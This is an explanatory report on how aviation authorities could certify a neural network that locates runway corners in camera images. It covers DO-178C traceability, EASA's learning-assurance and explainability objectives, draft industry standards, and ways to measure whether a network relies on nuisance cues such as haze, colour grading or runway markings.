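# Certification evidence that machine-learned aircraft perception relies on task-relevant features

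## How aircraft software is certified, and why a trained network does not fit

Certification is how an aviation authority decides whether an aircraft design meets the safety rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence, which for software is mostly about how people specified, wrote and checked the program.

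Some newer components are neural networks, which have no author in that sense because their behaviour comes from training on example data. Many of them do perception, which means turning the output of a camera or other sensor into a claim about the world, such as where the runway is. A network may find the runway in every test image by relying partly on features irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting or the look of the simulator that produced the images, and then fail when those change. An authority therefore has reason to care which properties of an image a network uses, as well as how often its answers are correct.

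### A network that finds a runway

The example used throughout is a network that marks the four corners of a runway in a picture taken by a camera on an approaching aircraft. Because the runway's true size and location are known, a computer can calculate the camera's position from where the corners appear in the picture. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues built a research version of such a network at Stanford and describe it in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026).

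The camera is often several kilometres away, and the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. Valentin and colleagues write that, for a typical approach, errors of more than two pixels may put the computed position off by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. A rough calculation shows why. An object of true width W at distance d covers w = fW/d pixels, where f is a constant of the camera, so the distance is d = fW/w. A small error δw in the pixel width produces a distance error of about d × δw/w. With w = 10 pixels, δw = 2 pixels and d = 3 km, that is 600 m. The real computation uses all four corners at once but is similarly sensitive to pixel errors.

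### From hazard to assurance level

Approval starts from the aircraft and works down to the software. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers work out what would happen if each function stopped or gave wrong results. Each harmful outcome is a "failure condition". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for transport-category aeroplanes, sorts these conditions into five classes of severity and limits how probable each may be. The severity also determines the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E for how rigorously the developers must work. The right-hand column below gives the usual DAL for each class.

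| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D |
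| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

Nobody can assign a DAL to the runway network on its own, because the severity of a failure depends on the installation. If the computed position only moves a symbol on a display, and the pilot can see the runway and has other instruments, a wrong position might be classed as major or lower. If an autopilot flies to touchdown on that position and nothing else checks it, the same error could be catastrophic. When engineers judge severity, the FAA lets them count both other systems that do the same job and a crew able to notice the fault.

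### What one in a billion applies to

The FAA traces the limit of 10⁻⁹, one occurrence per billion flight hours, to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one an equal share, or 10⁻⁹.

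The limit therefore applies to a single failure condition of the aircraft, averaged over the operating hours of every aeroplane of the type. Valentin and colleagues describe the limit more loosely, as a ceiling on catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. In the British reasoning, the ceiling for all catastrophic failure conditions together was a hundred times higher.

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to a failure condition, such as the aircraft descending short of the runway with nobody noticing, rather than to each error the network makes. One bad image need not cause that condition, because software can average over successive images, other sensors can disagree, and the pilot can abandon the approach. Suppose instead that every wrong answer counted as a catastrophe. If the runway network processed ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, it would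 be allowed only about one error in 36 trillion images, a rate too low for any test to establish.

A nuisance cue is a property of the image, such as haze or colour grading, that can change while the correct answer stays the same. A network that relies on one may get image after image wrong for as long as the misleading cue lasts. A second copy of the network gives no protection, since it would make the same mistake. The FAA treats any set of failures as one failure unless someone can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability.

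The FAA also limits the number to "statistically controllable" hazards, such as the failure of a pump that wears out at a rate engineers can measure. A mistake in a program has no such rate, because it is present in every copy from the first flight and takes effect whenever the triggering input arrives. Developers of simple systems can look for such mistakes with exhaustive tests. When a complex system would need too many tests, or nobody could list all the states to test, the FAA instead accepts "development assurance", which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The DAL sets how much of this work developers must do.

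### Requirements, code and tests

In aircraft certification, ARP4761 covers the safety assessment, ARP4754 the system as a whole, DO-254 electronic hardware and DO-178 software (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). The current edition of the software standard is DO-178C. The FAA accepts following the standard as one way to show compliance, though not the only one (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

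Traceability, a documented chain of links, is central to DO-178C. AFuzion's *DO-178 & DO-254 Traceability*, a training company's guide, gives the order: system requirements, then high-level and low-level software requirements, then code, then tests. In an invented example, a system requirement is that the system shall warn the crew when the aircraft is more than 50 m to the side of the approach path. A high-level software requirement states the comparison and how quickly the warning must follow. A low-level requirement names the variables. A few lines of code make the comparison, and a test feeds in 49 m and 51 m and checks the result. A reviewer can trace the links in either direction between any line of that code and the requirement that justifies it.

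Developers then check that every requirement has a passing test and that the tests together exercise the code's structure. At DAL A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means they must show that each yes-or-no condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "warn if the offset exceeds 50 m and the position is valid", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

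Checking which lines of code the tests run is one of the main ways conventional assurance exposes unintended behaviour. If every requirement has a passing test but some lines never ran, then a test or a requirement is missing, or those lines do something nobody asked for.

### What a neural network is, and how training sets it

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Valentin and colleagues used a type called a vision transformer, and for their runway images the calculation runs like this:

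1. The image enters as numbers. It has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes about 150,000 numbers.
2. The network divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of small square patches and turns each of the 256 patches into a list of 384 numbers.
3. A series of layers recalculates these lists. A layer multiplies the numbers by stored factors, called weights, adds up the products, passes some of the sums through a simple curve, and mixes information between patches.
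4. A short final stage turns the 256 lists into four pairs of coordinates, one pair for each corner.

The list of numbers that represents a patch is called its embedding. Embeddings are the network's internal description of the image, and the final stage receives only those from the last layer. In the Stanford network, the final stage has only about 1,500 weights, so nearly all the processing that distinguishes a runway from a field has to happen in the earlier layers, which produce the embeddings. A person learns little from reading an embedding, because its individual numbers don't generally correspond to nameable features such as "runway edge" or "blue sky".

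Training sets the weights. They begin at random values, or at values left over from training on other pictures. Developers supply images together with the correct corner positions, known as labels. A training program runs the network on some of the images and computes the loss L, a single number that grows as the answers move away from the labels. For each weight w it calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which tells how L would change if w rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

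w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole collection of images, thirty times in the case of the main Stanford network, and the developers then freeze the weights.

The update rule favours any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, whether or not it relates to runways. The Stanford images came from four sources (a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two suppliers of satellite pictures), and each source has its own look. If the runways in one source happened to sit lower in the frame, its colours would help predict where the corners are, and a network that used the colours would score better on those images. Researchers call this kind of learned rule a shortcut. On pictures from a real camera, it would not help and could make the network's predictions worse.

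### Why nothing in the network traces to a requirement

Part of the software can be traced to requirements. An engineer can write the requirement "multiply these two tables of numbers", write the code and test it. But that code would be the same if the network recognised cats. The network's ability to find runways comes from its millions of weights. No engineer chose any of them to satisfy a written requirement, so no weight can be traced to one.

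Code coverage fails too. A network of this kind contains hardly any branches, so a single test image runs practically every line, and the next million images add almost nothing to the coverage figure. A shortcut the network has learned would not show up as unexecuted code.

The gap begins with the requirements. Developers can write and test a high-level requirement such as "Locate each corner to within two pixels", but they cannot write the low-level requirements that should come beneath it, because those would have to state which arrangements of pixels make a runway in every light and at every distance. If they could, there would be much less reason to train a network. Werner and colleagues attribute the inadequacy of the existing standards to this change from requirements-driven to data-driven development. Valentin and colleagues observe that, in practice, assurance then often shrinks to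 a score on images held out of training. They add that such a score does not readily distinguish a network with a sound general method from one that relies on a chance correlation.

### The operational design domain and learning assurance

EASA has proposed guidance for this gap in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, and has released a draft of Issue 03 for comment until August (EASA, 2026). Two ideas from Issue 02 appear in almost everything written on the subject.

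The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions under which the learned component is meant to work. For the runway network, it would specify ranges for distance, approach angle, light and haze, and which airports are included. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the less detailed "operational domain" of the whole system. Carmakers use the term ODD for the whole vehicle, which causes some confusion. Developers use the ODD to decide which data to collect, and later to check that the data in operation still fall within it. A simulator's colour grading would not normally appear in an ODD, because it is a property of the training pictures rather than a flight condition.

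Learning assurance is the counterpart of development assurance for a trained model. EASA defines it as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the result performs as required, generalises to new data and is robust. Conventional development follows a V-shaped life cycle, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance follows a W, which is two Vs in sequence. Developers first prepare data, train the model and verify it, then implement the trained model on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. For now, EASA would accept networks trained on labelled data only where the learned item needs neither DAL A nor DAL B.

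Suppose two runway networks came through the same process, with the same requirements, code and ODD. On held-out images from the four sources, both place the corners within two pixels on average. One computes its answer from the edges and markings of the runway, while the other relies partly on the simulator's colours. Their test records are identical, and they will differ only on an approach where the colours match none of the training sources. What evidence could distinguish them before that flight?

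## What regulators ask for, and whether it includes internal features

In Europe, the rules on what evidence the runway network's developers would have to provide are still drafts. The most detailed text is Issue 02 of the concept paper, which EASA describes as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. Each objective is an instruction to the applicant, the company seeking approval. For many objectives, EASA also gives an "anticipated means of compliance", which is one way the applicant could meet the objective. None of this is binding yet, but EASA is writing binding rules based on Issue 02.

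### The texts and their status

The table shows the status of each text in early October 2026. Most of the dates come from a summary that EASA (2026) wrote for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, from AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and from the *WG-114* page of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body whose artificial intelligence working group is WG-114. The American entry is the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024).

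| Text | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Extension to more techniques and to advanced automation | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed general rules on trustworthy AI | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses still pending in September |
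| EASA's domain-specific proposal | Rules fitting the general framework into each part of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing machine-learning components | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Principles and planned work | Published 2024 |

An NPA, or Notice of Proposed Amendment, is the document in which EASA proposes new rules for comment. EASA wrote this one in response to the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's duties for AI used as a safety component in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. But the Act has limited direct effect on civil aviation and relies on the sector's own legislation, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, so the aviation rules have to supply the detail. According to EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*,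 the work builds on Issue 02 and will amend, among other things, the regulation on initial airworthiness and the related certification specifications.

Proposed Issue 03 matters less for the runway network, because the network learned from labelled pictures and Issue 02 already covers that kind of learning. Most of what Issue 03 adds concerns other methods and operations. EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (programs built from explicit rules and logic) and operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

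A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been preparing a document, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, since 2019. Neither organization has issued it. At a meeting with the FAA in August 2025, the committee was aiming for June 2026, although a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The slides from that meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first issue deliberately limited to models that learn from labelled data before installation and do not change in service, and to functions up to DAL C. It would not cover a runway network that steers an autopilot to touchdown with no independent check.

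The committee recognises the gap in traceability and would address it by controlling what surrounds the model. Developers would set requirements for performance, data quality and process for the whole system, and treat the model and its data processing as one bounded unit. SAE International and EUROCAE call this a "performance-based approach" because they consider safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Their account of how the draft protects safety does not include examining the model's internal features.

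The FAA's roadmap has no list of objectives comparable to EASA's. It separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and plans to draw on industry consensus standards, so the content of ARP6983 could matter as much in the United States as in Europe. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes doubt about how to use such systems and how to certify them with confidence.

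### Approval before the rules exist

EASA can approve a product before it finishes its rules. It can apply the material in Issue 02 to a single project, for example through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle a point that existing rules do not cover.

At least one learned perception system was moving towards certification. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the agency was working on several AI certification projects and that an AI-based traffic detection system might receive its certificate early in 2026. This forecast does not establish that EASA granted the approval. In its September 2026 summary, EASA still described AI assistance to aircrew as under exploration and named no approved product among its recent results. This is weak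 evidence either way, since the list covers guidance, research and rulemaking rather than certificates.

Little is public about the evidence behind the traffic system. CAPA mentions updated special conditions for large aeroplanes and a continuous safety assessment once the system is in service. In Issue 02, a continuous safety assessment means the applicant records data from daily operation and looks for departures from expected behaviour, such as inputs drifting from the conditions assumed in the ODD. This assessment could expose a harmful shortcut after approval, but only if the misleading cue appeared in service and someone recognised the resulting errors.

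Even a confirmed approval might be a poor precedent for the runway network. EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they share work with people, and gives enhanced visual traffic detection as an example of Level 1A, the lowest level that involves a human user. At this level the pilot's work hardly changes, and EASA sees no need for explanations beyond what existing flight-deck rules require. The pilot can also look out of the window for the other aircraft, whereas a position for landing in poor visibility is harder to check.

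### What the explainability objectives require

The EASA objectives most relevant to internal features are the nineteen on explainability, which carry the prefix EXP. One chapter covers the explanations that engineers, authorities and accident investigators need, and another covers those that pilots and other end users need.

For engineers and authorities, the core is short. Under EXP-01 the applicant lists who needs an explanation, apart from end users, and under EXP-02 it characterises what each of them needs. EASA expects those needs to support at least these goals:

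- a stronger link between input and output;
- detection of bias that remains in the trained model;
- absence of unintended behaviours.

A runway network that uses simulator colours is a fair example of both residual bias and unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant then has to identify and document methods that meet the explainability needs. Some methods explain the model as a whole, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate one part of the network. Others explain a single answer, for example with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced that answer. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and drew it up for convolutional networks, which process images differently from the vision transformer that Valentin and colleagues used.

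EXP-03 allows methods for the whole model "and/or" for single outputs, so an applicant could satisfy the wording with saliency maps alone. EASA sets no limit on how strongly a network may depend on an irrelevant cue, and gives no test of whether an explanation method finds such cues. The applicant must choose and document a method, and a weak one could pass. EASA expects to add objectives as researchers settle on better practice.

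EASA's guidance gives some support for looking inside the network. It acknowledges that the W-shaped process of learning assurance, with its evidence about data, training and test scores, may not give enough transparency about the "inner design of the ML model", particularly for neural networks. EASA also treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explanation, which it considers impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance. An applicant therefore could not offer an analysis of internal features in place of test results.

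The next six objectives concern the system in operation:

- EXP-04 calls for an indication of confidence in the output.
- EXP-05 to EXP-07 call for monitors on the inputs, the outputs and that confidence.
- EXP-08 and EXP-09 call for recordings from which people can later reconstruct events.

EASA says that records for accident investigation should include the sequence of inputs and outputs. It does not specifically ask for the embeddings the network computes between them, but an investigator with the images and an exact copy of the network could recompute them.

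Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover explanations for end users, which EASA considers necessary from Level 1B upwards, where a person relies on the system's output to make decisions. They deal mostly with clarity, level of detail and timing. EXP-17 has wider consequences because it requires the applicant to ensure that an explanation is valid, and EASA attaches no means of compliance to it. If the runway system displayed a message telling the pilot that it had computed the position from the runway's edges, the applicant would have to show that this was true. A low error rate would not show it, because a network that relied on colours might have the same error rate. A developer could avoid having to provide this evidence by displaying less explanation to the pilot.

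### The dispute over "situation representation"

For a requirement about internal features, Valentin and colleagues point to two human factors (HF) objectives elsewhere in Issue 02. HF-01 asks for a system with "the ability to build its own individual situation representation", and HF-03 for one that can "enable and support a shared situation awareness". Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" to mean an embedding. Read that way, the objectives would call for evidence about what a network's embeddings contain.

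The context does not support this, because both objectives are in the human-AI teaming section of the human-factors provisions, and EASA applies that section's objectives to Level 2B. At this level, a person and a system work jointly towards a goal, communicate and reassign tasks as they go. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with one human pilot. Pilots use "situation awareness" to mean knowing what is happening around the aircraft and what is about to happen. EASA chose "situation representation" as the machine equivalent to avoid describing the system as a person. It defines the term as information about the environment, the system and the end user, which the system processes to project the near-future situation.

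The means of compliance for HF-01 fits that meaning. The applicant should give the system access to the relevant parameters for long enough to form an accurate picture, and a computer with enough capacity to process them. Conventional software could do this with a table of named variables such as altitude, fuel, weather and the pilot's current task, so checking compliance would not require examining the inside of a neural network. For HF-03, the shared picture should reflect the pilot's own, and the system should be able to revise its picture when the pilot asks. The runway network alone holds no information about the pilot and does not predict future events. Neither objective would apply to it unless it formed part of a Level 2B system.

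The Stanford paper's reading of HF-01 goes beyond EASA's wording, though it is not absurd. In a virtual co-pilot, the runway network might supply the aircraft's position to the table of variables. If the network had derived that position from simulator colours, the table would be wrong and would not show why. An authority could sensibly want to know where such an entry came from, but that is an argument about what HF-01 ought to cover. EXP-02 and EXP-03 provide stronger support because they concern the trained model and EASA anticipates them at every level from 1 to 3.

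The draft industry standard, ED-324, is unlikely to settle whether certification evidence must cover internal features. SAE International and EUROCAE left human factors out of its first issue, and EUROCAE lists a separate draft report on human factors.

### Whether measured performance is enough

Different readings of particular objectives reflect a disagreement about evidence. A test estimates the error rate on the mix of images in the test set, but the authority needs to know the error rate on the mix that the aircraft will encounter in service.

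One can argue that measured performance is enough. If the developers make Q a faithful sample of P across the whole ODD, a shortcut that causes errors in service will also cause them in the test, at about the same rate. A shortcut that never causes an error in the ODD does no harm, so the authority has no reason to object to it. Examiners likewise license pilots by watching them fly, without examining how their brains work. Evidence about internal features also introduces errors, because someone has to decide what each feature means, and a wrong label could make a bad network look sound.

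This view is close to current regulatory practice. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific conference, EASA suggests questions that authorities could ask applicants. They cover how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the model performs well enough, whether it generalises and is robust, and how anyone would notice if it degraded in service. None concerns which features the model uses. This is easier to accept because the draft standard is limited to DAL C, which excludes the most dangerous functions.

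The opposing argument is that Q may not be faithful to P, because developers can match the two only in the respects they think of. For example, the two runway networks had identical test records, but every test image came from the same four sources as the training images. A million more images from those sources would give a more precise estimate of the error rate under Q, but no information about performance with a real camera. If an analysis of a network's features showed a strong response to colour, the developers would know to collect images in which the colours differ, a test they might never have thought of otherwise.

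Trade reporting partly supports this second view. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* argues that high accuracy is not enough for certification, and that engineers must also know how a model behaves in conditions unlike its training data. But engineers can learn some of this by testing the model in unfamiliar conditions, without knowing which features it uses.

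The disagreement is therefore about how well developers can know that Q resembles P. The case for relying on performance alone is strong when the ODD is narrow, developers have thousands of images from the actual camera, and a pilot can check the result. It is much weaker when most of the images are synthetic, as they are for the Stanford network, or when the dangerous conditions are too rare to photograph. Evidence about internal features would add most in those cases. It does not fully solve the problem, because researchers find the features by running the network on a collection of images that may also differ from P.

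### From evidence to an argument

Whichever evidence a developer collects, somebody has to explain why it supports approval. One scheme for doing so is the Overarching Properties, which FAA and NASA staff developed with industry as a possible alternative to following a detailed standard such as DO-178C. Instead of completing a prescribed list of activities, the applicant argues that the product has three properties:

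- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete, compared with what people actually need it to do.
- **Correctness:** the system does what that description states, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The FAA published a report that applies this scheme to a runway alignment system. The example network can show how one might make such an argument.

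For intent, the developers would have to justify the limit of two pixels per corner. They could calculate how far pixel errors shift the computed position at each distance, and show that the shift is acceptable for how the aircraft uses the position. They would also have to justify the ODD, for instance by comparing it with weather records from the airports concerned. If the pixel limit were too loose, the system could fail on intent even if the network performed perfectly.

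Measured performance belongs under correctness. The evidence would be test results across the operational design domain and a check that the network gives the same answers on the aircraft's computer as it did in the laboratory. The argument has to state the assumption that the test images resemble those in service, so a reviewer can challenge it directly. In a plain report of test scores, that assumption would probably go unstated.

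Innocuity is the property most relevant to shortcuts, and the hardest to apply to a trained network. In conventional software, the unrequired part might be a block of code that no requirement calls for, but a network has no such blocks. One reading would count a response to simulator colours as an unrequired part, even though it is spread over thousands of weights that also help to find the runway. This would be more useful than treating all the weights together as the required function, which would leave no unrequired part and make innocuity hold trivially.

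On the more useful reading, the developers can argue in two ways. They can try to show that the network has no such response, which means showing that they would have found one if it existed. Or they can accept that the response exists and argue that it is too weak to matter, for example because no plausible change in colour moves any corner by more than half a pixel. A reviewer would ask which colour changes they tried, whether haze or a different camera could produce others, and whether anything else in the picture changed at the same time. To answer, the developers need a definition of how much the output depends on one feature of the image.

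## What it means for a network to rely on a feature

A developer who claims that no plausible colour change moves a corner by more than half a pixel has to say what may change in the picture and what must stay the same. One way to do this is to write an image as

x = g(c, s)

Here c, the content, is everything about the scene that determines the correct output, and s, the nuisance, is everything else that affects the pixels. The function g is the camera or simulator that turns c and s into an image. For the runway network, c includes the runway's location and the camera's position and tilt, which determine where the corners fall in the image. Haze, sun angle and colour grading belong to s.

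von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) use a model of this form in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, which examines when a network can learn to separate the two parts. They treat an altered picture as a counterfactual: the picture one would have had with the same content and a different "style", their word for s. In their model content may influence style, as distance influences haze. A camera six kilometres from the runway looks through more haze than a camera one kilometre away, but the air on the same approach could have been clearer.

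Write f for the network. Its reliance on the nuisance, when s changes to s′ and c stays fixed, is

R(c, s, s′) = ‖f(g(c, s′)) − f(g(c, s))‖

The bars denote the size of the change. For the runway network, this size can be defined as the distance, in pixels, that the furthest-moving corner shifts. Changing only the haze measures the network's reliance on haze alone.

The definition should be restricted to changes that leave the corners possible to locate, because R is informative only for those. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that g is invertible, so the image always contains enough information to recover c. Thick fog breaks that assumption. If fog hides the runway, any useful network's answer will change, even if the network doesn't use fog as a cue.

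Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) describe both situations in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They simulated a small aircraft taxiing along a runway, steered by a network called TaxiNet that uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. From certain starting points, the aircraft turned towards a marking at the side of the runway and ran off the edge. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully. They also took a night image, in which the marking was dark, and brightened only the marking. The error grew with the brightness although the aircraft's true position had not changed, which is direct evidence of reliance on the marking. Elsewhere on the runway, the aircraft ran off at night because of a loss of content, as the centreline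 was too poorly lit.

### Average and worst case

Average reliance is the mean of R over the scenes and nuisance changes expected in service. Worst-case reliance is the largest R for any scene and nuisance change within the operational design domain (ODD).

Suppose developers render 10,000 approach images twice, with different colour grading. In 9,990 pairs the furthest-moving corner shifts by 0.1 pixels, and in the other ten it shifts by 5 pixels. The average is

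(9,990 × 0.1 + 10 × 5) / 10,000 ≈ 0.105 pixels

which looks negligible. But a shift of 5 pixels can make a runway that is ten pixels wide appear fifteen pixels wide. At a true distance of 3 km, the computed distance would then be 2 km. If all ten pairs show low winter sun, the error could last for a whole approach in that light.

Random sampling can easily miss the worst case. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to encounter the side-marking failure once. At that rate, a developer who stopped after 100 simulations would have about an even chance of missing it.

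### What can be mistaken for reliance

Across a set of approach images, the network's answers will correlate with haze even if the network ignores it, because distant runways look both hazier and smaller. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association between labels and some attribute of the examples. Such an association can exist in the data before anyone trains a network. Measuring reliance requires changing the haze while keeping the runway where it is.

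A network may also represent haze without using it. Researchers often test what an embedding contains by training a small second model, called a probe, to predict some property from it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered a property from language networks that could not use it for their task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) likewise found that a probe's high accuracy does not mean the network uses the property. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for edge strength and one for haze, and the final stage multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. A probe could read the haze exactly, but changing the haze number would not affect the output. A network could even reduce its reliance on haze by using haze internally to correct for the way haze weakens edges.

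Sensitivity to noise is another separate property. If every pixel receives an independent random error with a typical size of 10 brightness levels out of 255, the errors mostly cancel when averaged over the 224 × 224 pixels, and the mean brightness changes by only about 10/224, or 0.04 levels. A network that relied on the image's overall colour would therefore look very steady under noise, but its predicted corners could still move a long way if the whole image became slightly warmer in colour.

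Poor accuracy doesn't imply reliance either. A network that gave the same four corners for every image would be useless, but its reliance on haze would be zero. Reliance does imply some error. The correct answer is the same for both pictures in a pair, so if the network's answer shifts by R pixels between them, it was wrong by at least R/2 on one of them. But this error won't appear in the score if the test set contains only the picture on which the network was right.

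Some researchers nevertheless measure reliance by loss of accuracy, and their results show why this is difficult. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, altered photographs to suppress either texture or shape. A standard image classifier kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) objects that the two alterations may remove different amounts of useful information. When its experiments compared blurring and distortion at matched levels of information loss, all five networks of this type lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture.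 These alterations differed from those behind Burgert and colleagues' headline figures, which may partly explain the reversal. Either way, one cannot infer reliance from a fall in accuracy without knowing how much useful information the alteration removed.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In their simplest example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures arranged the same way, but does no better than random guessing once the shapes can appear anywhere, because it has learned the locations.

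Shape was the intended feature, but location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) also gave the right answer in the training pictures, so rules based on any of the three could reach the same low loss. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a medical case that is closer to the runway network with its four image sources. A network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. It could then make reasonable predictions from how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

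When several cues work, training tends to favour those that are easy to extract. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that networks preferred colour to orientation when both were equally valid. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguished how well a cue predicts the answer from how available it is. They made images of a square and a larger circle, with the colour of each partly predicting the correct class. The network favoured the circle's colour even when the square's was the better predictor. Colour grading would likewise have an advantage over a distant runway, since it affects every pixel and the runway covers very few. These are classification experiments, many on artificial data, so they make shortcuts in a runway network plausible but don't show that any particular one exists.

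Hermann and colleagues also point out that some reliance on a correlated cue can be optimal. If a runway's edges are blurred, knowing where runways usually appear in similar images reduces the average error as long as the pattern holds. An authority that prohibited all reliance on such cues could reject the network with the lowest error rate in service. Permitting a small amount of reliance is more reasonable, provided it is safe when the pattern breaks.

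### Which cues count as content

To use the model x = g(c, s), someone must first sort the properties of a scene into content and nuisance. A natural test is to change one property alone and see whether the correct corner positions change. Haze and runway edges are easy to sort this way, but several cues that a landing network might use are not.

Valentin and colleagues count horizon lines as content. On a standard three-degree approach, the aircraft's aiming point is three degrees below the true horizon, so the horizon is a good guide to where the runway should be. However, the skyline matches the true horizon only over sea or flat land. In LARD v2, the public image dataset that Valentin and colleagues used, one degree spans about 15 pixels near the centre of the full picture. A network that located the runway by measuring down from the skyline would therefore be off by about 15 pixels if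 a ridge rose one degree above the true horizon. Pilots have a similar problem. The FAA notes that a visible horizon helps them orient themselves, but also warns them about false visual references.

Approach lights lead up to the start of the runway. In clear daylight, switching them off does not move or hide the runway's corners, so they are a nuisance and the output should not depend on them. At night they may be among the few things the camera can see, so a network would have good reason to use them, but it would also have to distinguish them from the brightly lit streets and car parks that SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, lists among the causes of visual illusions on approach.

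A lake beside the runway is a reliable landmark if the ODD contains only that airport, but it would be misleading at any other. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with about half its airports in the training set and the rest in the test set, so that a network could not score well by memorising places. That split suits a network intended for many airports, but it would penalise a network intended for one airport for using a cue that might be legitimate.

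Bougacha and colleagues restrict their operational design domain (ODD) to good weather and to runways with a "piano", the row of painted stripes at the threshold. Relying on the stripes is acceptable within that ODD. If the ODD included snow, the stripes could be hidden while the runway's corners stayed in place, and the network would have to find the corners by other means or report that it could not. *Runway vs. Taxiway* (2025) describes an image classifier with 99.5% accuracy on its validation images that confused some runways with taxiways when the markings were faded or partly hidden.

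A parallel taxiway is a long paved strip with straight edges, often right beside the runway. Moving it would not move the runway's corners, so it is a nuisance, although its edges look much like content. The side marking that misled TaxiNet was similar. An edge or a painted line is content only if it belongs to the right object, so a reviewer who knows only that a network responds to edges cannot tell whether those edges are content.

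Repainting the number on a single runway does not move its corners. With parallel runways, the letter beside the number (L, C or R) shows which runway the aircraft should land on, and therefore which four corners are correct. Valentin and colleagues gave their network this information by painting a small coloured square in the corner of the image (red for left, blue for right, green for centre). The network has to rely on the colour of that square, though colour elsewhere in the image is mostly a nuisance. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, avoided having to choose between runways by limiting the ODD to situations where the aircraft is on the approach path of only one runway.

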